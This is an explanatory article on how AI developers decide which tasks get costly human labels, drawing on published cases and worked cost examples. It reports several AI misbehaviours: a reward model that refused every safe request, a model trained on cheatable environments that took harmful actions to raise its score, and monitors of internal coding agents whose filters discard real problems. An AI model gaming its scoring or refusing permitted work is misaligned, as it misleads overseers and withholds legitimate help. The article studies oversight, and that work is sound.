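# Deciding which AI tasks get fresh human judgments

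## What human labels are for and why they run short

A label is a recorded judgment of an AI model's output. It can be a score, a pass or fail, or a choice between two answers. Companies that build language models, the systems behind chatbots like ChatGPT, collect labels for each task they care about, such as answering medical questions. The labels show whether the model does the task well and safely, and they also serve as training material for the next version. Models now do more kinds of work than people can check, so companies also use judgments from other models, judgments borrowed from a different task, and old judgments of earlier models. These all cost less than a person's time, but any of them can be wrong in ways a person would have noticed. Companies therefore have to decide which tasks should get the human judgments they can afford.

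The example here is an invented developer whose model handles four tasks: customer-support replies, medical-information answers, code that comes with tests (small programs that run the code and check the result), and support replies in a newly added language.

### Four uses of human judgment

Training a reward model usually takes the most labels. People see two answers to the same prompt and pick the better one. The developer then fits a reward model, which gives every output a score r, so that the scores reproduce the choices people made. The standard formula is

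P(people prefer A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

so a lead of one point predicts that people pick A about 73% of the time, and a lead of two points about 88%. The developer next trains the language model to produce outputs that score highly. Random slips in the labels partly cancel out along the way, but a shared leaning does not. If reviewers like confident answers, the reward model scores confidence, and the trained model sounds confident on everything. Something of the kind seems to have happened. 凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026), a long Chinese-language feature on the people who train AI, describes chatbots trained on such ratings as very good at sounding clever and still too unreliable to be much use.

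Developers also need people to check an AI judge, which is a language model prompted or trained to grade outputs. People and the judge grade the same items separately, and the developer counts how often they disagree. A small random set of fresh human labels gathered for this check is called a pilot sample. A developer can use a few hundred of these labels to decide whether to rely on a million automatic grades, so each one is far more valuable than most human labels.

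Before release, a developer measures the candidate model by having people grade a sample of its outputs and comparing the pass rate with a fixed bar or with the previous model's rate. The developer uses these labels to decide whether to ship the model, hold it or fix it. A wrong label does harm here only if it contributes to a wrong decision. Error cost is the loss a developer should expect when a wrong label leads to a wrong decision on a task, and it is far higher for a wrong drug dose than for a clumsy support reply.

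After release, people review what the model tells real users, who ask things no test set contains. Part of this review follows complaints and automatic flags, so it misses problems that nobody reported and no system flagged. The rest is a random audit, in which people review outputs drawn by chance, whether or not they were flagged. Reviews of real traffic can also feed directly into training. *Inside 'Project Lily'* (Cox, 2026) describes leaked OpenAI documents in which contractors read a real ChatGPT prompt, summarise what the user wants, then rate and critique several generated replies.

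### One answer, four labels

Suppose a user asks the medical model whether they can take ibuprofen for a sore back while on lisinopril, a common blood-pressure medicine. The model replies that the two are generally fine together, that the user should take ibuprofen with food, and that the limit without a prescription is 1,200 mg a day. The reply is clear and friendly, but it leaves out that regular ibuprofen can weaken the blood-pressure medicine, and that the combination can damage the kidneys in older people and in anyone who has kidney disease or takes a diuretic.

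A fresh human label is a judgment a person makes now about current outputs of the task. In this example, a pharmacist reads the reply, notices the missing warning and fails it. A fresh label can still be wrong. A reviewer with no medical training would probably pass the same reply, and two pharmacists might disagree about how much a short answer has to cover.

An AI-generated label comes from a model instead of a person. An AI judge told to grade for accuracy, clarity and tone could easily pass the reply, because the fault is an omission and most of what the reply says is right. If the grading instructions include a line about drug interactions in vulnerable patients, the judge is much more likely to catch the omission. Companies pay a great deal for lines like that. One writer in 凤凰网's feature worked on a project for Mercor, a firm that sells training data to AI developers. She and her colleagues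 spent hours on each item, writing a question, an ideal answer and then a detailed list of what made the answer ideal. When a model later applies such a list, the label is still AI-generated, even though a person set the standard.

A transferred label is a judgment collected for one task and used for another, either directly or through a model trained on it. For example, the developer might score the ibuprofen reply with a reward model trained on customer-support choices. The reply would score high because support reviewers tend to like quick, direct, friendly answers, but those reviewers weren't considering kidney risks when they made their choices.

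A reused label is a judgment collected earlier for the same task, usually on an older model's output. Suppose a pharmacist passed last year's model on a question, and that model's reply included a kidney warning. If the developer stores the verdict with the question but not the reply, the new model gets the same pass even if its own reply omits the warning.

So one faulty reply could receive three passes and one fail. If the fault were instead a dose wrong by a factor of ten, all four sources might well agree, and the pharmacist's judgment would have added nothing new.

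### What the labels cost

Nobody has good statistics on what AI companies spend on human data. *Feeding the machine*, a feature from December 2025, reports rough estimates from investors and industry insiders that spending exceeded $10 billion that year, with the vast majority coming from about five companies. The sellers' revenue figures are firmer. Handshake has reached nearly $1 billion in gross annualised revenue from AI training, up from $550 million in January, according to two people familiar with its finances cited in The Information's *Mercor’s Fast Growth Relies on Biggest AI Companies, Documents Show*. Mercor took in $614 million in the first half of 2026, about 91% of it from companies that build large general-purpose models. That figure comes from a financial document reported by The Information and summarised in Chinese by 茄子 (2026), in *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年*.

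Mercor also says it pays 30,000 contractors more than $4 million a day, a claim that The Star's *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026) repeats. The claim is roughly consistent with 茄子's report that Mercor's revenue in June ran at $2 billion a year and that it passes about two-thirds of revenue to contractors, which comes to about $3.7 million a day. All these sums overstate what companies spend on judging outputs, because they also cover people writing questions, model answers and grading standards.

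Larger estimates of spending on human data call for more skepticism. Andrew Ho predicts that gathering data for specific skills will cost AI companies over $100 billion in the coming years, according to The Decoder's *Ex-OpenAI researcher bets $100 billion will flow into training data*, but Ho was leaving OpenAI to sell datasets. In an older estimate, Zhu and Kang's *Human Data is (Probably) More Expensive Than Compute for Training Frontier LLMs* puts the cost of data labelling in 2024 at about 3.1 times the cost of computing. They compared the revenue of major labelling companies with the cost of the final training runs of a handful of models, leaving out research computing and the data centres themselves. Their two case studies also assume $100 per labelled item. The ratio is fair evidence that human data had become a major expense, but it doesn't show much more than that.

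For a developer planning a budget, hourly rates matter more than industry totals. AITraining.jobs' *AI Training Jobs & Remote AI Trainer Jobs*, the front page of a job board, gave a median of $50 an hour on December 5, 2026, from 3,262 advertised rates. The same site's *The AI Training Rate Card* breaks the adverts down by field and by platform:

| Field | Lowest platform median, per hour | Highest platform median, per hour |
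|---|---|---|
| Medicine and nursing | $37 | $180 |
| Software and IT | $30 | $110 |
| Law | $20 | $141 |
| Finance and accounting | $18 | $180 |

These are offers, not wages paid, and a job board has some interest in making the work look lucrative. The offers vary partly because platforms hire in different countries. Some individual adverts go higher still. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026) relays a Bloomberg report of $400 an hour for civil rights attorneys and $170 for condensed matter physicists. At the other end, Fortune (2026) found Mercor offering bilingual experts as little as $10 an hour in January. At that rate, human review could be affordable for the developer's new-language task, if the reviewers are competent.

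The developer pays more than the reviewer receives. If other platforms keep about a third of revenue, as Mercor does, the developer pays roughly $270 for an hour advertised at $180. Five minutes of a pharmacist's time on the ibuprofen reply would then cost about $22 at the top rate in the table and a little under $5 at the bottom rate.

### How much there is to cover

Cox reports that OpenAI uses hundreds of contractors to review ChatGPT conversations, and that ChatGPT has more than 900 million users. Even if there were 1,000 reviewers, each judging ten replies an hour for forty hours a week, and each user got only one reply a week, the reviewers would see one reply in 2,250. Having people judge every reply at $50 an hour would cost $4.5 billion a week. At that rate, the industry's estimated spending on human data for all of 2025 would cover a little over two weeks.

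A few hundred replies drawn at random are enough for a decent estimate of how often a model fails at one task, however many replies it produces. The AITraining.jobs rate card lists prices for 73 kinds of work, fields and languages. If a developer bought 400 labels for each, at six minutes a label and $50 an hour, the total would be around $146,000. A leading AI company can afford that for every release, which makes it seem as if there is no real shortage of labels.

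A sample of 400 replies finds only common faults. If a model gives a dangerous medical answer once in 10,000 replies, the sample will contain no such answer about 96% of the time. An overall rate also hides differences within a task (the model may do well on questions about headaches and badly on questions about pregnancy), and every new version of the model puts the old results in doubt. Training a reward model can take many thousands of labels on a single task, and a small developer may not have $146,000 to spend on labels.

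Automatic checks can replace some human judgments. A computer can run a piece of code and see whether it works, but, as 凤凰网 points out, no objective test shows whether a financial analysis or an advertisement is good. Companies spend heavily to make more tasks checkable. Barber and Denain, writing for the research group Epoch AI, cite a September 2025 report that Anthropic had discussed spending over $1 billion in a year on reinforcement-learning environments, simulated settings where a model practises tasks and receives a score. Ho's doubt about how far this can go is more persuasive than his forecast. He argues that most work depends heavily on context, and that even when observers can see one good way to do a job, they struggle to tell whether a different way would have been good or bad. Of the invented developer's four tasks, only code can be checked automatically, and only for the behaviour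 its tests cover.

### Too few labels, or nobody able to judge?

Researchers often describe the problem with human oversight as a limit on what people can understand. Anthropic's *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (2022) defines the problem as supervising systems that may outperform people at most of the skills a task requires. In *Scalable oversight as a quantitative rather than qualitative problem* (2024), the AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris argues that a simpler case is more central, in which an AI system takes so many actions that people don't have time to understand them all, even though a person could eventually understand any one of them.

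Shlegeris argues that a developer overseeing many actions has to decide how much human labour each one gets, and that this amount determines how subtle a fault the reviewer can catch. It will be far less than the budget of the whole project, so a harmful action can get past reviewers who would have found the problem with that entire budget. For example, a pharmacist with twenty seconds may pass the ibuprofen reply, but with three minutes probably won't. Shlegeris expects much of the risk to come from early powerful models that are not that much smarter than people. For those models, the gap between what reviewers could catch with the project's full budget and what they can catch with the labour allotted to each action is widest.

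In the discussion under the post, one reply explains that the reviewer needs to know how good the given answer is but doesn't need to know the best answer.

Shlegeris also distinguishes two ways that labels run short. Throughput is too low when the budget doesn't buy enough labels. Latency is too high when labels arrive so late that AI agents sit idle waiting for approval, or a model that learns as it goes trains on stale feedback. For the invented developer, low throughput mostly hurts the training of reward models, and high latency mostly hurts the review of deployed outputs, where more users read a bad medical answer the longer its review takes. Adding reviewers increases throughput but may do little to reduce latency if each item still needs an hour of thought.

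If larger models learn more from each label, the best plan may be to buy far fewer labels and make each one much more carefully, instead of following the usual habit of collecting as many as possible. Shlegeris offers this as a possibility that needs research. A commenter pointed him to a paper in which larger reinforcement-learning models did learn from fewer samples, but the experiments involved several interacting agents, so they don't establish that the same is true of language models.

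The distinction disappears for sufficiently subtle actions, as Shlegeris says. If overseeing an action properly would take more than the project's whole budget, it makes no difference whether people could never judge it or just can't afford to. More time also doesn't help when the reviewer lacks a fact that reading can't supply, such as whether the person asking about ibuprofen has healthy kidneys. And there may be too few people, whatever the budget. *Quick thoughts on “scalable oversight” / “super-human feedback” research*, a forum post, offers the opinion, which is hard to test, that all available human labour would be insufficient for making AI systems robustly safe and that models will have to learn more from each label.

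Shlegeris also offers an argument without measurements, and he asks for studies of how the quality of oversight changes with the resources devoted to it. His argument still fits the four tasks well, because a support agent, a pharmacist, a programmer and a speaker of the new language can each judge a typical output in minutes. It is most likely to fail for code, since a large change to a program can hide a backdoor (a concealed way in for an attacker) that would take days to find.

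### The decision

The developer makes two choices. It decides how much human time each task gets, and it decides which items that time is spent on.

Let B be the budget for human judgment over some period. For each task i, let w_i be the hourly price of a suitable reviewer, t_i the hours one label takes, and h_i the reviewer hours the developer assigns. The developer first sets every h_i so that the total of w_i × h_i stays within B, which gives each task n_i = h_i / t_i fresh human labels. The developer then picks which n_i of the model's outputs on that task a person will judge.

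The first choice depends on the value of information, meaning how much a piece of evidence is expected to reduce losses by changing a decision. If the developer would ship the support model whatever the next hundred labels showed, those labels have no value for the release decision. The second choice involves active learning, which means choosing items to label so that a model learns as much as possible from each label. This suits training a reward model but not estimating a failure rate, because items picked for being instructive are not typical. A developer that wants both from the same reviewers has to divide their hours between the two tasks.

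## How AI companies report dividing the work

Several AI companies have partly explained how they make the first choice, how much human time each task gets. The accounts here that describe training in most detail date from 2022 to 2024. Those from 2026 mostly describe who reviews what a deployed model did and who approves the settings a new model trains in.

### People for helpfulness, a model for harm

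Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, described an influential division of this work in *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022). The company trained a chatbot using human labels for how helpful its answers were and AI-generated labels for how harmful they were. On harm, people supplied only about ten written principles, which it called a constitution, and a few worked examples.

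The training had two stages. In the first, a model trained only to be helpful answered prompts that people had written to provoke bad behaviour. It then criticised its answer against a randomly chosen principle and rewrote it, repeating this several times, and Anthropic trained a new model on the final versions. In the second stage, the new model wrote two answers to each harmful prompt, and an AI judge picked the better one according to one of the principles. Anthropic combined the AI judge's choices with human choices about helpfulness, fitted a single reward model to all of them, and trained the new model to score well on it.

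Bai and colleagues gave several reasons for no longer using people to label responses for harm. Crowdworkers had rewarded evasive answers in earlier training, so the previous chatbot often refused to discuss controversial questions. Correcting this with human labels would have required collecting a new set, whereas a company can change a written principle in a minute. They also pointed out that nobody can read tens of thousands of labels and understand their combined effect.

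Crowdworkers preferred the new chatbot to earlier ones trained on human labels for harm. However, Anthropic had told these crowdworkers to choose the less evasive of two equally harmless answers, and the older labels had rewarded evasion. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from a clearer statement of what the company wanted, which human labellers could have followed too. Bai and colleagues also say that they could have mixed human and AI-generated labels for both helpfulness and harmlessness, and that they used no human labels for harm because they wanted to demonstrate the technique. Their split therefore doesn't show that human judgments of harm are useless.

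### OpenAI's 518 labels

OpenAI tried a more detailed version of the same idea two years later. In *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024) broke a safety policy into short true-or-false statements about an answer, such as "the answer contains an apology" or "the answer criticises the user". They had found that language models classify answers more accurately when given one narrow question at a time than when given a whole policy to apply.

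For each statement, an AI judge gives the probability that it is true. The researchers then add these probabilities, suitably weighted, to the score from an ordinary reward model:

R(p, c) = r(p, c) + w_1 φ_1(p, c) + … + w_N φ_N(p, c)

Here p is the prompt, c is the answer, r is the score from a reward model trained on human choices about helpfulness, φ_i is usually the probability that statement i is true, and w_i is its weight. To find the weights, the researchers took pairs of answers in which the policy ranks answer a above answer b, and minimised the average of

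max(0, 1 + R(b) − R(a))

This penalty disappears once the better answer leads by at least one point.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a user asks for malware. The reward model was trained only on helpfulness, so it gives working malware 3 points and a polite refusal 1 point. The judge assigns a 95% probability that the first answer contains forbidden content (weight −4) and a 90% probability that the second is a clear refusal (weight +1). The malware then scores 3 − 3.8 = −0.8 points and the refusal 1 + 0.9 = 1.9. The refusal now leads by 2.7 points, so there is no penalty.

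The new human labels in this system covered 518 answers. Researchers marked which statements were true of each answer, then rewrote the judge's instructions by hand until its verdicts mostly matched theirs. This set serves a similar purpose to a pilot sample, but the researchers had a model generate answers to cover the different rules instead of drawing them at random from the outputs of the model under training. The largest judge agreed with the researchers about 94% of the time and the smallest only 44%, so a developer can't assume that a small, cheap judge will be accurate enough.

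Mu and colleagues compared this with the usual method, in which annotators who had labelled similar prompts for months rated four answers to each prompt from 1 to 7. The first model trained on those ratings refused every safe request in the test set. Only a third of the examples for safe requests included a bad answer, so the reward model hadn't learned that refusing a safe request is a fault. This gap caused the refusals even though the safety labels made up only about 1% of the reward model's data. The researchers added bad refusals by hand and trained again. In another experiment, some annotators favoured answers that gave people considering self-harm a US hotline number, which is useless outside the US.

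For the final comparison, researchers on the team judged answers without knowing which model had written them:

| Labels used in training | Answers free of unsafe content | Safe requests the model didn't refuse |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 93.6% | 98.1% |
| Helpfulness, plus human safety labels | 100.0% | 84.7% |
| Helpfulness, plus AI-judged rules | 97.3% | 97.0% |

Mu and colleagues combine the two columns into a single score that treats an unsafe answer and a needless refusal as equally bad. The AI-judged rules score 97.1 and the human labels 91.7. Per hundred answers checked for each fault, the rules produced about 2.7 more unsafe answers than the human labels and about 12.3 fewer needless refusals. On these figures, a company that considers an unsafe answer more than four and a half times as bad as a needless refusal would prefer the human-labelled model, although the mix of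 requests in real traffic would change that threshold.

The trade-off isn't fixed, though. When the researchers set large weights by hand in a test on a smaller model, the resulting model was about as safe as the one trained on human labels and refused far fewer safe requests.

Mu and colleagues say they made this choice mainly because human safety data is expensive and goes out of date when a policy changes. Since it is hard to write rules for something like a good essay, they suggest using rules for faults that are easy to state and human preferences for qualities such as overall coherence. They also warn that having a model assign safety labels reduces human supervision and could magnify the model's biases.

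Both of these systems used a model for the safety labels and kept people for the helpfulness labels, because a company can write down most of what it wants a model to refuse but not most of what makes an answer useful.

### Nvidia's three kinds of judge

Nvidia, the chip company, reduced the human share further. Its *Nemotron-4 340B Technical Report* (2024) describes a language model trained with about 20,000 human-annotated items after the initial stage. Half were examples for the model to learn from, and half were ratings of answers, which Nvidia used to train a reward model. Models generated over 98% of the data at this stage. Nvidia says it did this because good human data takes a lot of time and money to collect, and the existing public datasets were no longer good enough.

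To teach the model which answers to prefer, Nvidia needed pairs with a better and a worse answer. If a prompt had a known solution, as in two public collections of maths problems, Nvidia compared each answer with the solution. If a prompt included a requirement that a program could verify, such as a specific format, Nvidia used a program to check the answers. For most prompts, which had no objective answer, Nvidia first used a general language model as an AI judge. The judge compared each pair twice, with the answers in reverse order the second time, and Nvidia kept the pair only if both verdicts agreed.

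Later, Nvidia replaced that judge with its own reward model, trained on the 10,000 human ratings to score answers on helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. On a public test of answer pairs that are hard to tell apart, the reward model picked the better answer 87% of the time and the general judge 54%, where guessing would get about 50%. This is strong evidence that a modest number of human labels can be worth buying even when AI-generated ones are nearly free. The reward model ranked most of the 300,000 pairs in Nvidia's largest set of training pairs, so the 10,000 ratings affected far more comparisons than people could have made for the same money.

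Nvidia wanted the new pairs because they covered a wider range of prompts than the human ratings did, so it was partly relying on transferred labels. Results from the same public test give some reason to worry about that. The reward model scored 92% on the main collection but only 67% on a group of older datasets. Nvidia thinks this is probably because it hadn't trained the model on data from them.

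Nvidia generated a large pool of programming problems and solutions and, somewhat surprisingly, used a language model to assess whether they were correct and well made. It kept about 800,000 after filtering. If a developer's coding tasks already come with tests, those tests are a better check than a language model's assessment.

People were involved again at the end, when trained annotators graded the finished model's answers to 136 prompts in ten categories, an average of about 14 per category. That is far too few to show that the model has become slightly worse in one category, though it is enough to notice if the model has gone badly wrong.

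### How many people Anthropic uses

A 2026 disclosure from Anthropic suggests that many people still take part in the process, though these papers could give the opposite impression. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the company's August risk report says that roughly 50,000 people used its human-feedback platforms between May 2025 and April 2026 and generated around 133 million exchanges with its models, an average of about 2,660 per person.

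Outside vendors vetted these people, most of whom could hold open-ended conversations instead of only rating a fixed set of answers. The 133 million exchanges are not a count of labels, because one rating may cover a long conversation and some exchanges were attempts to make the model misbehave. Bai and colleagues wrote in 2022 that training on human feedback typically took tens of thousands of labels. Unless only a tiny fraction of the exchanges led to a judgment, Anthropic now collects far more human feedback than that, even if it is a small share of the company's training data.

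Anthropic published the figures because it discovered that its filters against helping with biological weapons hadn't been running on these platforms. To find out whether anyone had taken advantage, it had Claude Sonnet 5 read every message a person sent in the period. The model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams, 378 came from deliberate attempts to test the model's defences, and 62 remained. Staff read those 62, plus 30 of the test transcripts chosen at random, and found no clearly concerning misuse.

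The staff couldn't have read 133 million exchanges, so they had to narrow them down automatically. But The Next Web describes a random draw only from the test transcripts. The people who read those 92 transcripts could tell whether Sonnet 5 had raised false alarms, but not how many dangerous conversations it had missed. To find that out, they would have needed to audit a random sample of the conversations it didn't flag.

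### From millions of sessions to about fifty a week

Companies now routinely use the same funnel on AI agents, which are models that carry out long jobs by themselves. In March 2026 OpenAI described five months of monitoring the agents that write code inside the company. According to IT Brief UK, the system covered tens of millions of sessions, and about 1,000 set off moderate-severity alerts, which went to human reviewers on OpenAI's safety and security teams. Many of those alerts came from staff deliberately testing the system. No real session reached the highest severity.

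Anthropic's researchers do a similar amount of reading. The blogger thezvi (2026) quotes the company's description of its process in *Anthropic Risk Report*. Claude models read records of what agents did inside the company, a second automatic stage removes common false alarms and summarises the rest, and researchers read on the order of 50 sessions a week. OpenAI's 1,000 alerts over five months work out to about 46 a week. The similarity could be a coincidence, or both companies may set their alarms to produce about as much as a small team can read carefully.

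By thezvi's reading of the report, Anthropic's second filtering stage cuts false alarms by a factor of about 185, but for two of the things measured it also discards most of the real problems. He thinks this is probably tolerable if the losses are close to random, because a model that misbehaves repeatedly will still get caught. It is much worse if the filter keeps missing the same kind of problem.

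According to IT Brief UK, OpenAI's main evidence that its monitor works is that it flagged every interaction employees had separately reported, along with others. This check is useful, but it covers only problems that an employee noticed.

For models that work alone for very long periods, OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a monitor that can pause a session and alert the user, who reviews what happened and decides whether the work should continue. The users here are OpenAI's own staff, so the company still pays for their time, but they already know what they asked for, which a separate reviewer would have to reconstruct. However, they also want the job finished and may approve it too quickly. Because the agent is paused during the review, a slow decision delays the work but doesn't allow further damage.

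### Using unhappy users as a signal

OpenAI has tried looking at how users react in ordinary ChatGPT conversations. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) describes AI judges that search past conversations, where users' settings allow it, for people who become more upset or discouraged as the conversation goes on. The judges then look for anything ChatGPT did that could have caused the change, and group similar cases. ChatGPT was roughly twice as likely to break the Model Spec, OpenAI's written rules for how its models should behave, in conversations where the user's mood worsened.

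OpenAI's reason is that tests before release can't anticipate everything people will do with a model. In one of Sheahan's examples, a user asked for a spreadsheet macro to delete some data, but the wording could have meant certain cells or entire rows. The model assumed entire rows, and the user lost all their data. A reviewer who saw only the code might well have passed it, because the mistake became obvious when the user complained.

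Human experts still do some of the judging. They labelled the severity of problems in a separate test set, and OpenAI compared the AI judges' scores with theirs. GPT-5 matched the experts more closely than two older models did, so this sort of screening seems to improve with better models.

The signal would miss the ibuprofen reply from the invented developer's medical task. The user leaves satisfied with a clear, friendly answer, and if the drug combination harms their kidneys, they are unlikely to come back and tell the chatbot. Sheahan reports that the judges found some problems that users apparently hadn't noticed, but the search still began with conversations in which somebody's mood had changed. The signal suits customer support much better, because customers tend to show annoyance when a reply doesn't help.

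### Checking the settings that produce labels

Anthropic also uses people to check the simulated environments its models train in. This is probably among the most valuable ways a company can use human judgment, because one environment can produce a huge number of scores, and a person who finds a fault in its scoring corrects all of them at once.

According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), automatic systems reviewed every environment before and during training, and a person had to rule on each one they flagged. By spring 2026 the company was producing environments faster than it could vet them. In April it stopped all changes for about a month and rebuilt the review process. During the freeze it flagged more than 10% of the environments in use for problems such as broken tasks and scoring that a model could cheat, and it returned them to use only after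 someone had fixed them.

After several security incidents that summer, Anthropic paused its higher-risk environments for several weeks and built a new automatic monitor for them. Most training has resumed. Some high-risk environments are staying off until people can review them by hand, and others until a better version of the monitor is ready. Anthropic is accepting the delay because it doesn't trust the monitor enough for the riskiest cases.

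To test what bad environments can do, Anthropic also deliberately trained a model on 80 real environments where models had cheated the scoring or could do so. In simulations, that model was willing to take potentially harmful actions to get a high score, and none of the public Anthropic models tested behaved as badly. Anthropic doesn't think flawed environments are the only cause of bad behaviour, but the experiment supports its decision to spend people's time on them.

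Anthropic found that human reviewers had also made mistakes, dismissing some correct flags as false alarms and leaving flawed environments in training too long. It is now making flags harder to dismiss.

### The rules of thumb

The table sets out who or what does the judging in each of the better-documented cases, with the main reason the company gives.

| Source | Programs and answer keys | AI judges and reward models | People | Reason given |
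|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bai and colleagues | None described | Which of two answers is less harmful | Which is more helpful; comparison of finished models | Rules are quicker to change than labels |
| Mu and colleagues | None described | Whether each safety statement is true | Helpfulness; 518 answers for tuning the judge; final check | Human safety data is costly and goes out of date |
| NVIDIA | Maths answers; required formats | Most other comparisons; generated code | 10,000 ratings; 10,000 other items; final check on 136 prompts | Human data is slow and expensive to collect |
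| Sheahan | None described | Worsening mood, its cause and its severity | Severity labels for testing the judges | Tests before release miss what happens in real use |
| Anthropic | None described | First review of every training environment | Rulings on flagged environments; some high-risk ones in full | Flawed environments contribute heavily to bad behaviour |

A company following these examples would use a program wherever a program can determine the answer. It would have AI judges assess the qualities it can describe in narrow written rules, and have people assess the rest. It would use many of its human labels to build and test the automatic judges rather than to train the model directly. In review, models would read everything and people would read what the models flag, but work that could have the worst consequences would wait for a person to review it.

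For the invented developer, that means running tests on code, using human preferences for the tone of support replies, and writing rules for mistakes such as promising a refund the company doesn't offer. Medical answers are harder to assign to one method. The developer could have pharmacists write statements like "warns about kidney risk when the user takes a blood-pressure medicine" and label a few hundred answers to tune a judge. However, Mu and colleagues tested their method mostly on whether and how a model refuses. A judge can see that in the text of the answer, but it needs medical knowledge to detect a missing drug warning.

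These examples are least useful for the new language. Sheahan says that OpenAI's judges worked across multiple languages but doesn't give their accuracy in each one, so a developer would need its own evidence before trusting a judge in the new language.

These are also the practices of very large companies, which can afford to build a good judge because they will use it millions of times. A small developer with a few thousand outputs a month might find it cheaper to have people read a sample instead of building a judge.

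### What the companies don't disclose

Companies disclose much more about their methods than about the quantities involved. Stanford CRFM, a research centre that scores AI developers on openness, covers the Claude 4 models in its *Anthropic Transparency Report*. In it, Anthropic says that contractors choose between answers, run safety evaluations and try to make models misbehave. The company gets human data from its own teams and various outside vendors, and it publishes standards for crowdworkers' wellbeing.

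It doesn't name its main sources of human data, publish the instructions it currently gives them, or say what the workers earn or where they live. It also withholds the sources and purposes of its AI-generated data, the total amount of training data, and how that data divides among languages and subjects. For most of these items, it says the information is proprietary and publishing it would help competitors.

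An outsider therefore can't work out, for example, what share of Anthropic's labels on medical questions came from people. The Next Web's account doesn't break down the 133 million exchanges by task. Anthropic's post on training environments reports that more than 10% had problems, but not how many environments there were or how often reviewers wrongly dismissed a flag.

OpenAI leaves a similar gap in its work on users' moods. Sheahan says that conversations with worsening mood are about twice as likely to break the rules, but not how often conversations break them in general. If one in ten ordinary conversations breaks the rules, a person reading those with worsening mood would find a violation in about one in five. If the ordinary rate is one in a thousand, they would have to read about 500 to find one.

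## Putting a price on each task's errors

AI companies publish few of the quantities a developer needs for this decision, so the developer has to estimate them for its own tasks. It can collect the estimates in an error-cost table that lists, for each task, how many outputs the model produces, how often the automatic label is wrong, what a wrong label leads to, how soon anyone notices, and whether anyone can undo the damage. The developer then prices false passes, which let bad outputs through, separately from false fails, which block good ones.

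Kapoor, Horvitz and Basu used a grid of such prices in *Selective Supervision* to decide which voice messages people should label. They expressed the costs of errors and labels in the same currency so they could subtract one from the other. The invented developer can do the same in dollars. The figures below are guesses about what happens each month if its AI judge is unreliable.

| | Medical answers | Support replies | Code | New-language support |
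|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outputs a month | 100,000 | 500,000 | 40,000 | 20,000 |
| Share that are false passes | 0.2% | 2% | 0.25% | 10% |
| False passes a month | 200 | 10,000 | 100 | 2,000 |
| Likely result | Wrong or missing treatment | Customer has to write again | Bug in a working program | Customer gives up |
| When anyone notices | Weeks later, or never | Within hours | Days to months later | Often never |
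| Can the developer undo it? | Sometimes not | Yes | Usually | Yes, if it finds out |
| Cost of one false pass | $2,000 | $2 | $100 | $3 |
| Cost of one false fail | $40 | $3 | $5 | $3 |
| Monthly cost of false passes | $400,000 | $20,000 | $10,000 | $6,000 |

The $2,000 is an average over very different outcomes. Suppose one false pass in ten leads to $1,000 of extra appointments and tests, one in a hundred leads to an injury that the developer prices at $190,000, and the rest do no harm. The appointments and tests then add $100 to the average, and the injuries add $1,900. If only one false pass in a thousand led to an injury, the average would drop to $290.

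On the medical task, a false fail costs less than a false pass, since the user loses a good answer and has to ask a pharmacist. On the support task it costs more, because an employee has to write a reply that the model had already got right. If the judge also wrongly blocks 1% of outputs on both tasks, the monthly total rises by $40,000 for medical and $15,000 for support.

How long a fault goes unnoticed matters as much as the price of each error. If one gap in the judge's instructions causes all 200 medical errors, the developer loses about $40,000 if it takes three days to find the gap and $2.4 million if it takes six months.

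### How wrong the guesses can be

False passes on the medical task cost 20 times as much in total as those on the support task. If the developer has overestimated the medical price tenfold, the medical total falls to $40,000, which is still twice the support total. The medical total also stays higher if the developer has only underestimated the support error rate tenfold. If it has made both mistakes, the support total is $200,000, the medical total is $40,000, and the ranking reverses. Smaller mistakes can also erase the medical task's lead if all four guesses, two error rates and two prices, are off by a little more than a factor of two in the direction that narrows the gap.

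The medical task also stays ahead of code and the new language after any single tenfold change. The order of the other three tasks is much less certain. For example, a tenfold increase in the price of a new-language error brings that task to $60,000, well ahead of support. The developer can be fairly confident about putting the medical task first, but shouldn't rely much on which task comes second.

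### When to send one answer to a person

The same prices can determine whether a person should check a particular answer. The standard rule comes from Chow's *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970), which dealt with pattern-recognition systems that can decline to decide. Researchers call this a reject option, although the system only passes the item on.

Let p be the chance that the automatic label is wrong, L the loss if it is, and c the cost of a review. Acting on the label loses pL on average. If the reviewer is always right, sending the item to a person costs c. The developer should therefore refer the item when

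pL > c, or equivalently p > c / L

If a review costs a fifth as much as an error, the developer should act on the automatic label only when it is more than 80% likely to be correct. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) uses this example to point out that the exact probability doesn't matter once it is past the threshold. The developer would act on the label at either 88% or 96%.

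The rule assumes that a correct automatic decision costs nothing. If a correct decision costs K, a referral costs R and an error costs E, the threshold becomes (R − K) / (E − K). Guan, Zhang and colleagues (2018) give this more general form in *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown*.

*LLM Performance Predictors* (2026) prices human checks of a language model's content-moderation decisions by the reviewer's time and hourly rate. By that method, the invented developer's pharmacist costs $22 a reply at the top advertised rate, as worked out earlier. If the judge passes a medical reply, a pharmacist should see it whenever the chance of a fault is above 22 / 2,000, or 1.1%. At the bottom advertised rate, a check costs about $5 and the threshold is 0.25%.

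### When the two mistakes have different prices

The developer can also block a reply without asking anyone, so it really has three options. Let p now be the chance that the medical reply is faulty. The expected costs are:

- passing it automatically: $2,000 × p
- blocking it automatically: $40 × (1 − p)
- sending it to a pharmacist who is always right: $22

Passing a reply is cheapest when p, the chance that it has a fault, is below 1.1%, and blocking it is cheapest when p is above 45%. The pharmacist should review everything in between. A reply with a 30% chance of a fault would cost $600 to pass, $28 to block and $22 to review.

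*What are the Differences between Bayesian Classifiers and Mutual-Information Classifiers?* (Hu, 2011) gives the general version, in which each type of mistake has its own threshold, equal to the cost of review divided by the cost of that mistake. Review is never worth buying if it costs more than the product of the two mistakes' costs divided by their sum. For the medical task, that limit is about $39.

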